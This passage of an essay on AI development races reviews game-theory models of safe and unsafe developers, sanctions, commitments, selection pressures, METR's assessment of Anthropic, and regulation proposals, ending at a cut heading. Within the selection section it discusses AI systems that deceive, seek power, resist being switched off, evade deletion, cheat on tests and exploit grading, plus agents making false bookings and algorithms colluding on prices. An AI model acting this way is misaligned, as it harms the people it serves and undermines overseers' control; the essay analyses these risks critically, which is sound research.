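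The simulation repeats the race many times in a population of, for example, 100 developers, who tend to copy those with higher payoffs. A developer with payoff f_A adopts the strategy of one with payoff f_B with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))), where β is the strength of selection. Developers also occasionally switch strategy at random.

When the race is short, the prize outweighs everything else. The average payoffs per round, in units of B/W, are then approximately:

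| Developer | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe | s(1 − p) | s(1 − p)/2 |

The factor s appears because an unsafe developer finishes in fewer rounds and so earns more per round.

Safety is better for all the developers if two safe ones earn more than two unsafe ones. This requires 1/2 > s(1 − p)/2, or:

p > 1 − 1/s

Whether safety spreads without help is a separate question. In a large population, a strategy is more likely to take over from its rival than the reverse if its payoffs against the two kinds of opponent have the higher sum. For safety, this means 1/2 + 0 > s(1 − p) + s(1 − p)/2, or:

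p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, the boundaries are about 0.33 and 0.78. One value of p from each of the three regions shows what a perfectly enforced safety rule would do:

| p | Payoff if all are safe | Payoff if all are unsafe | What spreads without a rule | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.675 | Unsafe development | Payoff falls 26% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Unsafe development | Payoff rises 67% |
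| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.075 | Safe development | None |

Between the boundaries, selection among developers favours speed, even though a population of safe developers would do better. Similarly, selection among cells can favour a mutant that harms the body. Below both boundaries, unsafe development benefits developers individually and collectively, so punishing it reduces the total benefit, which is over-regulation in the formal sense.

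Developers who start out safe and then copy their rival's last move do not change the boundaries, because an unsafe rival is already ahead by the time they respond, and it stays ahead. Adding competitors leaves the lower boundary unchanged but raises the upper one, which for N teams is 1 − 1/(N × H_N × s), where H_N is 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N. When s is 1.5, the upper boundary rises from 0.78 with two teams to 0.94 with five, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, who then wins.

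I think "safety wins unaided" slightly overstates what happens above the upper boundary. A lone safe developer facing an unsafe rival still gets about nothing there, but would get a small positive payoff by being unsafe too. Safe developers take over in the simulations because chance sometimes produces enough of them to meet each other. A few real companies already racing unsafely could continue to do so, and a temporary rule might get them to stop.

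Han and colleagues reach a different conclusion for very long races, in which the benefits of each round matter more than the final prize. With b = 4, c = 1 and no monitoring, unsafe development is better for the developers whenever p is below 0.5, but developers who copy their rival's last move hold it back whenever p is above 0.25. Between these values, Han and colleagues would encourage risk-taking. This result depends on a questionable assumption in the payoffs, that a developer who copies an unsafe rival escapes the risk of disaster. If that developer bore the same risk as the rival, the 0.25 threshold would rise to 0.5 and the gap would close.

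### Sanctions and rewards

A follow-up paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), models a race in which safe developers can slow an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to share research. The sanction also slows the developer who imposes it.

Sanctions can work even when they are wasteful. If a sanction cuts both sides' speed by the unsafe developer's full speed, neither can finish. Developers who sanction then have the advantage over unsafe ones whenever p is above 1 − 1/s, which covers the whole region where rules help. The advantage may not last, because safe developers who leave the punishing to others can replace the punishers and then lose to unsafe newcomers.

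Sanctions that slow the punisher a little and the target a lot cause over-regulation. Suppose a sanction reduces the punisher's speed by 0.3 and the target's by 1. With s at 1.5, the punisher slows to 0.7 and the unsafe developer to 0.5, so the punisher wins the race. Safe development then spreads even at p = 0.1, where it reduces the average payoff by 26%.

Rewards avoided this problem in the simulations. A developer can speed up a safe rival by s_β, perhaps by sharing staff or knowledge, at a cost of s_α to its own speed. Rewarding developers then have the advantage over unsafe ones when:

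p > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s)

If the boost exceeds the cost by 1, the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.56. But safe developers who accept rewards without giving any do better than those who give them, so rewarding stays rare. In the region where rules help, sanctions reduced unsafe development at least as much as rewards did in most conditions. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when the risk is unknown, and sanctions when there is early evidence that it is high.

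The temptation also depends on how much of the prize the winner keeps. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing models for concentrating on winner-takes-all races, and mentions shared safety tests and proposals to spread extraordinary AI profits more widely. If the winner in the short race had to give the loser a quarter of the prize, the upper boundary would fall from 0.78 to 0.67. An equal split would lower it to 0.33 and remove the conflict between individual and collective interests.

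### Voluntary commitments

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, tried to remove the need for a regulator to know which region a race is in. In their model, two developers can agree before racing to act safely. If one breaks the agreement, the other developer or an outside institution slows the violator down. A developer that refuses to commit is not punished.

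The most important strategy in this model is to commit to safety, keep that commitment and punish partners who break theirs, but develop unsafely against anyone who refuses to commit. A refuser therefore cannot easily overtake a safe rival. Two committed developers get 1/2 each. In any pairing that includes a refuser, both develop unsafely and get s(1 − p)/2 each. If committing lowers a developer's payoff only slightly, which strategy does better depends only on whether 1/2 is larger than s(1 − p)/2. This is also the condition for safety to be better for all the developers.

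With commitments, safety can therefore spread once the risk reaches about 0.33 rather than 0.78, and speed is not suppressed below that level. In the simulations, openly unsafe developers prevailed at low risk and committed ones at intermediate risk. When sanctions were weak, some developers promised to be safe and then cheated, so the scheme still needs enforcement. It also requires committed developers to abandon safety whenever a rival refuses to join, which is hard to recommend if a disaster would hurt other people.

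### How people play the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a similar game on 338 people recruited online. They played in pairs, and in each round they chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, which also paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone furthest won a prize but risked losing all their earnings. The probability of this loss rose with their share of unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

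In the two-developer model, unsafe development spreads at 60% and safe development spreads at 90%, but players made about the same proportion of unsafe choices in both conditions. Their general willingness to take risks, measured separately, did not predict their choices either.

A rival's behaviour mattered more. When two players were level and one had just made a safe move, the odds that this player's next move would be unsafe were about 80% higher if the rival had made an unsafe move. Players who had fallen behind were also more inclined to take risks. The researchers had not planned these analyses and caution that the associations may not be causal. Still, the results give reason to doubt that real developers would start acting safely just because the risk to them passed a calculated boundary.

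*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested leading language models on the same game, including versions with more than two companies, and found that the models followed more extreme policies than the human players did.

### Unknown risks and imperfect enforcement

The case against punishing speed at low risk depends on someone knowing that the risk is low. Suppose s is 1.5 and a regulator thinks p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.6. A safety rule gives an average payoff of 0.5. Having no rule gives 0.675 at the lower risk and 0.3 at the higher, an average of 0.4875. The two policies are nearly equal because the average risk, 0.35, is close to the lower boundary. If the regulator could learn p first and impose the rule only when it was 0.6, the average would rise to 0.5875. Learning p would therefore add 0.0875 to the payoff of the better blanket policy, while choosing that policy over the other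 adds only 0.0125.

Commitments move this problem from the regulator to the developers. In the simulations, developers find the best strategy by copying others who have already raced and either won or suffered a disaster. They cannot learn this way about a disaster that has not happened yet, and if the first one were bad enough, it would be too late to learn from it.

Enforcement is also imperfect. In *To regulate or not*, monitors catch an unsafe developer with some probability in each round, but a developer that is caught loses only that round's benefit. This penalty has almost no effect in a short race, where nearly all the value is in the prize for winning.

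Suppose a regulator instead confiscates all of an unsafe developer's winnings with probability d, which multiplies its payoff by a further 1 − d. At p = 0.6 and s = 1.5, safety spreads only if d is above about 44%. If the regulator also wrongly confiscates the winnings of 10% of safe developers, d has to be above 50%, and the payoff when everyone is safe falls from 0.5 to 0.45. At a false-positive rate of 40%, that payoff is only 0.3, no better than in an unpoliced race.

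### When harm falls on everyone

The most important assumption is that a disaster harms only the developer who risked it. In a supplementary analysis, Han and colleagues let a disaster take away some or all of a safe rival's payoff too. This did not change the boundaries for a short race, because a safe developer who has lost the race has almost no payoff left to lose. But the analysis still leaves out harm to people outside the race.

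Adding them changes the result considerably. Let D be the damage a disaster does to outsiders, as a multiple of what success would be worth to everyone, developers included. Safety is then better for society when 1 > s(1 − p − pD), or:

p > (1 − 1/s)/(1 + D)

The upper boundary stays at 0.78 for two developers with s at 1.5, because damage to outsiders does not enter the developers' payoffs. The lower boundary falls quickly:

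| Damage to outsiders (D) | Rules can help when p is between |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 and 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.17 and 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.03 and 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.003 and 0.78 |

Over-regulation is still possible where failures do limited damage or are extremely unlikely. For example, with D at 100 and p at 1 in 1,000, a safety rule would still reduce total value. But for technologies that could cause a catastrophe, a rule can be justified even when the risk is far too small to worry a developer.

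Voluntary commitments are also less adequate in this case. Developers choose to commit only when p is above 0.33, because committing benefits them only above that value. With D at 10, a race with a p of 0.1 would stay unsafe, although society would be better off if it were safe. Making such a race safe requires a mandatory rule, or liability large enough to make developers account for the damage to others.

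Two other models directly address catastrophic risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Tan's *The Suicide Region* uses one to explain why the United States and China are accelerating investment while acknowledging that AGI could cause a global catastrophe. It treats them as players who each want to move first, whereas standard investment theory predicts that they would wait when the outcome is so uncertain.

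Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves resources from safety to speed and makes AGI more likely to be disastrous when it arrives. This agrees with the usual effect of adding teams in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, resource regulation, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor can each improve welfare, but only in some environments.

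## What competition among AI developers risks without enforcement

In the race models, developers compare payoffs or copy rivals who earn more. Another argument against unpoliced competition is that if developers that skip precautions grow faster, they will come to dominate the industry, even if nobody makes such calculations or sets out to be careless.

### From competition to selfish systems

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, applied this argument to AI systems themselves in 2023. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, summarises the argument before criticising it. In outline, it runs:

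1. AI systems vary, new versions resemble earlier ones, and the more successful versions spread, so natural selection can act on them.
2. Companies and armed forces adopt the most effective systems to beat their rivals, and give them more decisions to make because human checks are slow.
3. Systems with weaker constraints have more options. A system that only avoids getting caught breaking the law can do everything a law-abiding system can, and more.
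4. Over many versions, selection favours systems that deceive people, gain power and resist being switched off.

Boudry accepts that AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection but disputes that selection will make them selfish. Extra options help a system spread only if nobody penalises it for using them.

Assadi argues more broadly in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that competition can lead to an "evolutionary future" that almost nobody would have chosen. For example, farming fed more people per acre than foraging, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. Digital minds that compete for work might similarly evolve goals that nobody wanted them to have.

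Assadi argues that a world government, strong coordination among states or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent this outcome. If the outcome is inevitable without at least one of them, its probability is at least the probability that none arises. For example, if each has a 30% chance of arising given that the others have failed, the probability of the outcome is at least 34%. To bring that minimum below 5%, each would need a chance of about 63%.

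Assadi also notes that societies can keep disadvantageous practices for a long time. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, though nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably make these countries less competitive. If competition takes centuries to eliminate such practices, it may be of little use for predicting how AI companies will behave in the next few years.

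### Firms, models and copies

Selection can act on at least three kinds of unit in AI development, and each could favour a different harmful trait:

| Unit | How it spreads | What it competes for | Harmful trait that could spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | It grows, or others imitate it | Customers, investment and staff | Releasing models before testing them properly |
| Model | Developers base new versions on it | Test scores and sales | Getting high scores without doing the task |
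| Copy of a model | People or AI systems run more copies | Computers to run on | Evading deletion |

Selection at one level need not produce the same trait at another. A reckless firm can sell an obedient model, for example, and even a model trained by a careful firm can cheat on tests. Copies of a model start out identical, much like the cells of a body that has just grown from a single cell. Selection among them requires differences, such as changes that users make to models they have downloaded.

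*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, is mainly about models and copies. It defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. In its "breeder" scenarios, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, while in its "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in open environments without that control.

AI systems could also evolve faster than organisms because they can pass on what they have learned. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes three methods: selection among existing variants, inheritance of learned improvements, and agents directing the search for improvements themselves. A single developer could use all three, so rapid evolution does not depend on rivalry between firms.

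### Breeding or wild selection?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development resembles dog breeding more than evolution in the wild. Breeders select for friendliness and rarely breed dogs that attack people. AI developers likewise decide which models to build on, and they retrain models that behave badly. The more that intelligent planning guides selection, the less reason there is to expect the selfishness that evolution produces in wild animals.

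One test of this analogy is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of AI agents that modify their own code. It picks an agent from an archive, uses a language model to create a new version, and tests that version. Müller and his co-authors see it as a step towards an ecosystem. But Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents produce offspring.

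Müller, Steels and Szathmáry reply that breeders select farm animals for traits such as milk yield, which hardly affect whether people can control them, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could make it harder to control. Many different parties also select AI. Even if a company selects for obedience, later users may select for engagement or the ability to evade filters, and markets can favour quick release over safety.

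Boudry answers that AI developers still act as breeders when there are many of them with different aims. Thousands of people bred dogs for different traits, and a similar variety of developers should make it less likely that AI systems all become dominant and selfish. If a company builds an addictive chatbot, the harm comes from the company's pursuit of profit, as with cigarettes. Chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control.

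I think this is a good answer to the claim that AI will develop a drive for dominance, but a weaker one to the claim that competition will spread harmful traits. Dog breeders' aims differ from one another, whereas rival AI developers all want high test scores and early releases. If a model can raise its score by cheating without its developer detecting it, selection will favour cheating even though nobody wants it. The cigarette comparison also weakens the answer, since it implies that a competitive market can spread a harmful product. Chess programs are limited evidence because they can act only on a chessboard.

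Both sides agree that AI systems reproducing without human control would be dangerous. Müller and his co-authors compare incomplete attempts to remove them to antibiotics, which kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones. Ofria's self-copying programs evolved evasion in this way, by pausing during his tests. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has not led to catastrophe. Rana and Singh propose assessing how well the whole system around a model can evolve, because one cannot tell from the model alone whether people still control its reproduction.

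### When buyers reward safety

Competition can also favour safe products. Boudry's main examples are aviation and nuclear power, which became safer as they grew. Airlines that neglect safety lose customers, and most AI users want accurate, cooperative systems. Even a hostile government has little use for a weapon that might turn on it. Boudry also quotes the writer Will Rinehart, who argues that pressure to release new models has given companies strong incentives to improve their alignment tools, which help make AI behave as its developers intend.

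These industries are poor examples of competition without enforcement. Regulators license aircraft and reactors, and Boudry complains that nuclear rules are now too strict. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. The examples support only the weaker claim that competition and safety can coexist under enforcement.

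Without enforcement, a developer has reason to prevent the failures that it would pay for. Suppose a precaution would delay a release and cost the developer $50 million in sales. It would prevent a failure that has a 1% chance of happening and would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $20 billion. The precaution saves the developer an average of only $10 million, so skipping it is more profitable, even though the expected harm, including the developer's share, is $210 million. If the failure had a 10% chance of happening, the precaution would save the developer $100 million on average, and the developer would take it out of self-interest.

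Buyers also can't reward a safer product unless they can recognise it. They can easily tell when a chatbot insults them, but not whether its developer skipped a test for a rare and dangerous ability.

Even well-informed buyers may reward a system that serves them at other people's expense. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine competing AI systems that make false restaurant bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, which leaves some tables empty and hundreds of people unable to dine. Each system does its job well, and a diner who switched to an honest one would probably get a table less often. Trivedi and colleagues also cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating explicitly.

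### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Faster development could make all of these problems harder to catch, because developers would have less time to find faults in one model before building the next. The most detailed public evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is an independent group that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

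METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave multiples between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

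METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, but called this judgement very uncertain. It was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

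Readers cannot fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Competition therefore reduced what the public could learn about a safety question. But publishing the details could have intensified the race, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take fewer risks when they know less about their rivals' capabilities.

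The evidence also lacks a finding on how Anthropic divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety work, which matters more for judging whether safety suffered as the company sped up. METR had planned to check this, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. Without it, the assessment shows that one company sped up, but not whether that company neglected safety or whether competition made it speed up.

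Anthropic has a safety threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally, judged that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, the company announced in a securities filing that it had, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

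In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold. A developer that sets its own thresholds also decides when it has reached them, and it has a reason to delay that decision when rivals are close behind. METR did not show that Anthropic did this.

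### Cases of weaker and stronger precautions

There is more direct evidence that rivalry affects precautions. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to assess new models, compared with several months for earlier ones. People familiar with the work blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, so shorter tests were not necessarily worse.

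In the same month, OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could weaken its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause makes OpenAI's precautions depend partly on its rivals', though adopting it did not itself weaken any safeguard.

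Anthropic went further in February 2026, when, according to TIME, it dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, explained that one company's commitments made little sense if its competitors were racing ahead.

Rivals have also copied one another's precautions. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Competition for a good reputation may have encouraged this, but governments may have too. Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies.

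### Would a single developer take fewer risks?

A developer may cite its rivals when it cuts testing, but this doesn't prove that competition caused the cut, because rivals are also a convenient excuse. The developer might want to save money, please investors or release a product it believes is safe. A better study would compare how long the same developer tests its models when a rival is about to release one and when no rival is.

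A developer without rivals can also be reckless. The Soviet state had no commercial competitors in nuclear power, yet it built the Chernobyl reactor with serious design flaws and did not tell the operators enough about them. People inside a monopoly can still want to meet deadlines and hide mistakes, and their customers cannot leave for a safer supplier.

Some technical dangers do not depend on competition either. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to exploit the grading. This is one expert's forecast, and it has no stated probability. A single developer using the same training methods would face the same problem, though it might have more time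 to solve it.

Competition matters most when a developer recognises a danger and wants to slow down. Without rivals, the developer would lose only the benefits of an earlier release, but if it has close rivals, it may also lose customers and influence over how others build the technology, and a rival may release a similarly dangerous system just as soon.

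## Would central control narrow AI innovation and safety research?

A developer that wants to slow down but fears losing to its rivals would gain from a rule that slowed every developer. The rule might also stop useful work, and how much would depend on its form. Current proposals range from nonbinding commitments by companies to a single project that would replace those companies.

### From voluntary standards to a single project

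Governments can restrain AI developers in five main ways, from weakest to strongest:

- Voluntary standards are practices that companies agree to follow and can later abandon.
- Audits let outsiders check a company's safety work, and may be voluntary or compulsory.
- Licences bar anyone from developing or releasing certain systems without permission.
- A power to halt training lets a government stop or delay work on a particular model.
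- A single project reserves the most advanced development for one national or international organisation.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence combines voluntary standards with voluntary audits. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and a board committee that oversees the rest. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

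The companies agreed on dates only in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee |

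No date binds the auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet every deadline before anyone knew whether its controls worked.

Anthropic's chief executive wants much stronger measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside audits and independent evaluators inside companies. His plan would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and let the government block training or releases, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Anthropic has started with an experimental 14-day wait, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). It also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still considers a general pause "infeasible and undesirable".

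In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They want the option to slow development but do not ask anyone to use it yet, and the letter would not itself create a power to halt training. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose something closer to a licence, with shared limits on how capable systems may become. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

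A single project would be the most extreme form of central control. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop artificial general intelligence. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) explains that the president might be able to use the Defense Production Act to reserve computing resources for such a project. Doing so could in effect ban the largest training runs elsewhere, though experts dispute whether it would work without approval from Congress or the courts.

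Stronger measures become more likely in January, when Democrats take control of Congress. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects the White House to be less receptive.

A stronger measure does not always make developers more alike. A company that must wait 90 days can still use any method, whereas a voluntary standard that names particular safety tests may lead every company to run the same ones. In biology, policing and bottlenecks differ in the same way.

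### Would rules protect the largest companies?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it should restrain. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the normal outcome, because an industry has more to gain from shaping its rules than most voters have from opposing those efforts.

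Sacks bases this criticism on fixed costs, which large laboratories can absorb, "especially when their product is a single model family". Suppose an audit costs $500,000 per model. A large laboratory with one model pays that once and can easily afford it. If 200 small firms each adapt a model for their own customers, they pay $100 million in total, and some will give up.

Licensing could be harder on developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, than on developers of closed ones. Developers cannot recall weights after releasing them, so they may be unable to meet a licence condition that requires them to prevent misuse. In a 2023 joint statement, Mozilla and its co-signatories argued that openness lets independent researchers examine models and helps newcomers compete, and that hasty regulation could concentrate power.

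No study has measured how an AI licensing law affects competition. But fixed costs appeared to discourage small French firms and app developers from innovating, so Sacks's concern is reasonable. How far it applies to Amodei's plan depends on which models the law would cover.

Amodei's proposals concern frontier models, the most advanced ones. Training one costs far more than an audit, so the audit alone would exclude few developers. Legislators can also exempt smaller companies. California's SB 53, for example, applies its strictest requirements only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A law like this might not cover the small custom models that Sacks wants to protect.

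But exemptions leave some risks uncontrolled. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that users can download and customise until few safeguards remain. If those models are dangerous enough to regulate, small firms will face the fixed costs after all. The dispute is partly about how dangerous small models are, and neither side can settle that by pointing to the other's motives.

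The proposed wait is harder to explain as regulatory capture, because it would hurt the leading company most. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead and has to wait 90 days before using its new model for research, a rival could catch up. A wait might still hurt a small company that cannot afford to keep its staff while a model sits unused, but few small companies are at the frontier. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, whereas companies seeking protection usually prefer one national standard that they can influence.

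None of this shows that large companies should write the rules. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supports regulation but warns against leaving its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. Harré draws on work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson to argue that early decisions about AI regulation could determine for a long time who benefits from the technology, because institutions tend to persist.

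Audits can restrict competition, mainly through their cost. Licences can restrict it more directly, because the issuing authority decides who may compete. A single central project would eliminate competition at the frontier, including from newcomers with better ideas.

### Who does safety research, and on what?

Central control could also narrow the search for ways to make AI safe. The size of this effect depends on how varied the research already is.

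AI safety is a small field. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, with roughly 500 more on policy and other non-technical work. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was for years its largest philanthropic funder.

Delaney, Guest and Williams examined the research of three companies in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024). They found 80 relevant papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them into nine approaches. Three kinds of work had few or no papers and seemed unlikely to attract much more company interest:

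- model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study them
- multi-agent safety, which concerns what happens when many AI systems interact
- safety by design, which aims to build systems whose structure makes them safe

Companies have more reason to study methods that also improve their products, such as better ways of learning from human feedback. Their rivals have the same incentive, so competition doesn't necessarily produce varied research. But the count of published research leaves out unpublished work, and Anthropic has since published several studies of model organisms, which suggests research gaps can close without government direction.

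Secrecy also narrows research, because outside scientists cannot study a model or result that a company keeps to itself. Central control may not end this secrecy. In June 2026 the White House set up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models and kept its contents confidential. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the framework.

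### When does variety help researchers find the truth?

The philosopher Kevin Zollman built models of this problem in 2007 and 2010. In them, scientists repeatedly choose between two methods, use the one that looks better, and share their results with their neighbours in a network. If everyone sees everyone else's results, an unlucky run of results can persuade the whole community to drop the better method. Nobody then uses that method, so no new evidence appears to correct the mistake. Communities with fewer connections found the better method more often, but took longer.

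Zollman's example is research into the cause of stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 stomach biopsies found no bacteria, and most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria were responsible. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right.

A simpler calculation shows both sides of the trade-off. Suppose an established safety method succeeds in 50% of trials, and five groups each try the same new method ten times. A group that decides alone keeps the new method if at least five of its trials succeed. If the groups pool their results, they all keep it when at least 25 of the 50 trials succeed.

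| Situation | Groups decide alone | Groups pool their results |
|---|---|---|
| New method succeeds 60% of the time, but everyone drops it | 0.01% | 5.7% |
| New method succeeds 40% of the time, but at least one group keeps it | 90% | 10% |

When groups work independently, they almost never lose a better method, but one of them usually persists with a worse one. This does little harm while the method is still in the laboratory, but could be very dangerous if a company relied on it to control a powerful system. That is a reason to treat research and deployment differently.

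Variety can also last too long. Zollman found that either sparse communication or strongly held initial beliefs could help a community, but the two together kept scientists divided long after the evidence should have settled the matter. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) showed that sparse communication helps only when the problem is hard, with few researchers, small samples or little difference between the methods. AI safety may often meet these conditions, since few groups can test methods on the most advanced models and failures can be rare.

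Experiments on whether groups do better when their members share less information have given mixed results. Derex and Boyd (2016) had small groups combine ingredients into virtual medicines, and groups whose members saw only some of the others' results invented more complex medicines than groups whose members saw all of them. But when Mason and Watts (2012) had groups of 16 search a hidden landscape for oil, the better-connected groups did better, even on a landscape where sparse connections should in theory have helped. Both experiments used games that lasted minutes, so they are only weak evidence about a research field.

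Zollman's result also complicates the case against secrecy, because companies that hide their results may preserve a variety of methods. But secrecy also prevents others from building on what those companies have learned. A rule that required companies to publish results but let them choose their own methods would let others build on that work, though it might reduce the variety of methods unless someone continued to fund unpopular approaches.

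### Common rules and extra time

Audits need not make research more uniform. An auditor can ask a company to show that its model will not help someone build a weapon, but let the company choose how to show it, much as the Clean Air Act left the method to carmakers. Under the accord, each company sets its own minimum standards, so the six companies' standards could differ. They have also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could spread good practices but might encourage everyone to optimise for the same tests.

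A public authority can also fund varied research. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund that invited proposals from fields such as economics, cognitive science and the theory of computation. Companies would have had little reason to fund some of this work. Such a fund narrows research only if it replaces other funders or restricts who may study advanced models.

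Slowing development could compensate for some loss of variety. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that capabilities should advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. Suppose ten research approaches each have an independent 5% chance per year of solving a problem. The chance that at least one succeeds within a year is about 40%. Five approaches would have the same chance over two years, so doubling the available time would make up for halving the number of approaches.

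A wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen a six-month model development cycle by at most a third to a half. Safety research would gain overall if the rule eliminated fewer than a quarter of the approaches with a 60-day wait, or fewer than a third with a 90-day wait. A wait by itself should eliminate very few approaches.

This calculation assumes that researchers can use the extra time well. Some safety problems may be visible only in more capable models, so delaying those models could also delay the research. Amodei's proposed wait partly avoids this problem because it begins after training, when researchers have a new model to study, whereas blocking the training run would leave them with only the old one.

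A single AI project poses the greatest danger to variety in research, because one group of managers could decide which approaches receive staff and computing power. Good managers might still pursue several approaches, as the Manhattan Project did. It developed several ways of enriching uranium at once, and when its first design for a plutonium bomb proved unworkable in 1944, a smaller team was already working on another. But outsiders could not examine the project's work or question its aims, so only insiders could decide whether to pursue alternatives.

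### Different companies, similar mistakes

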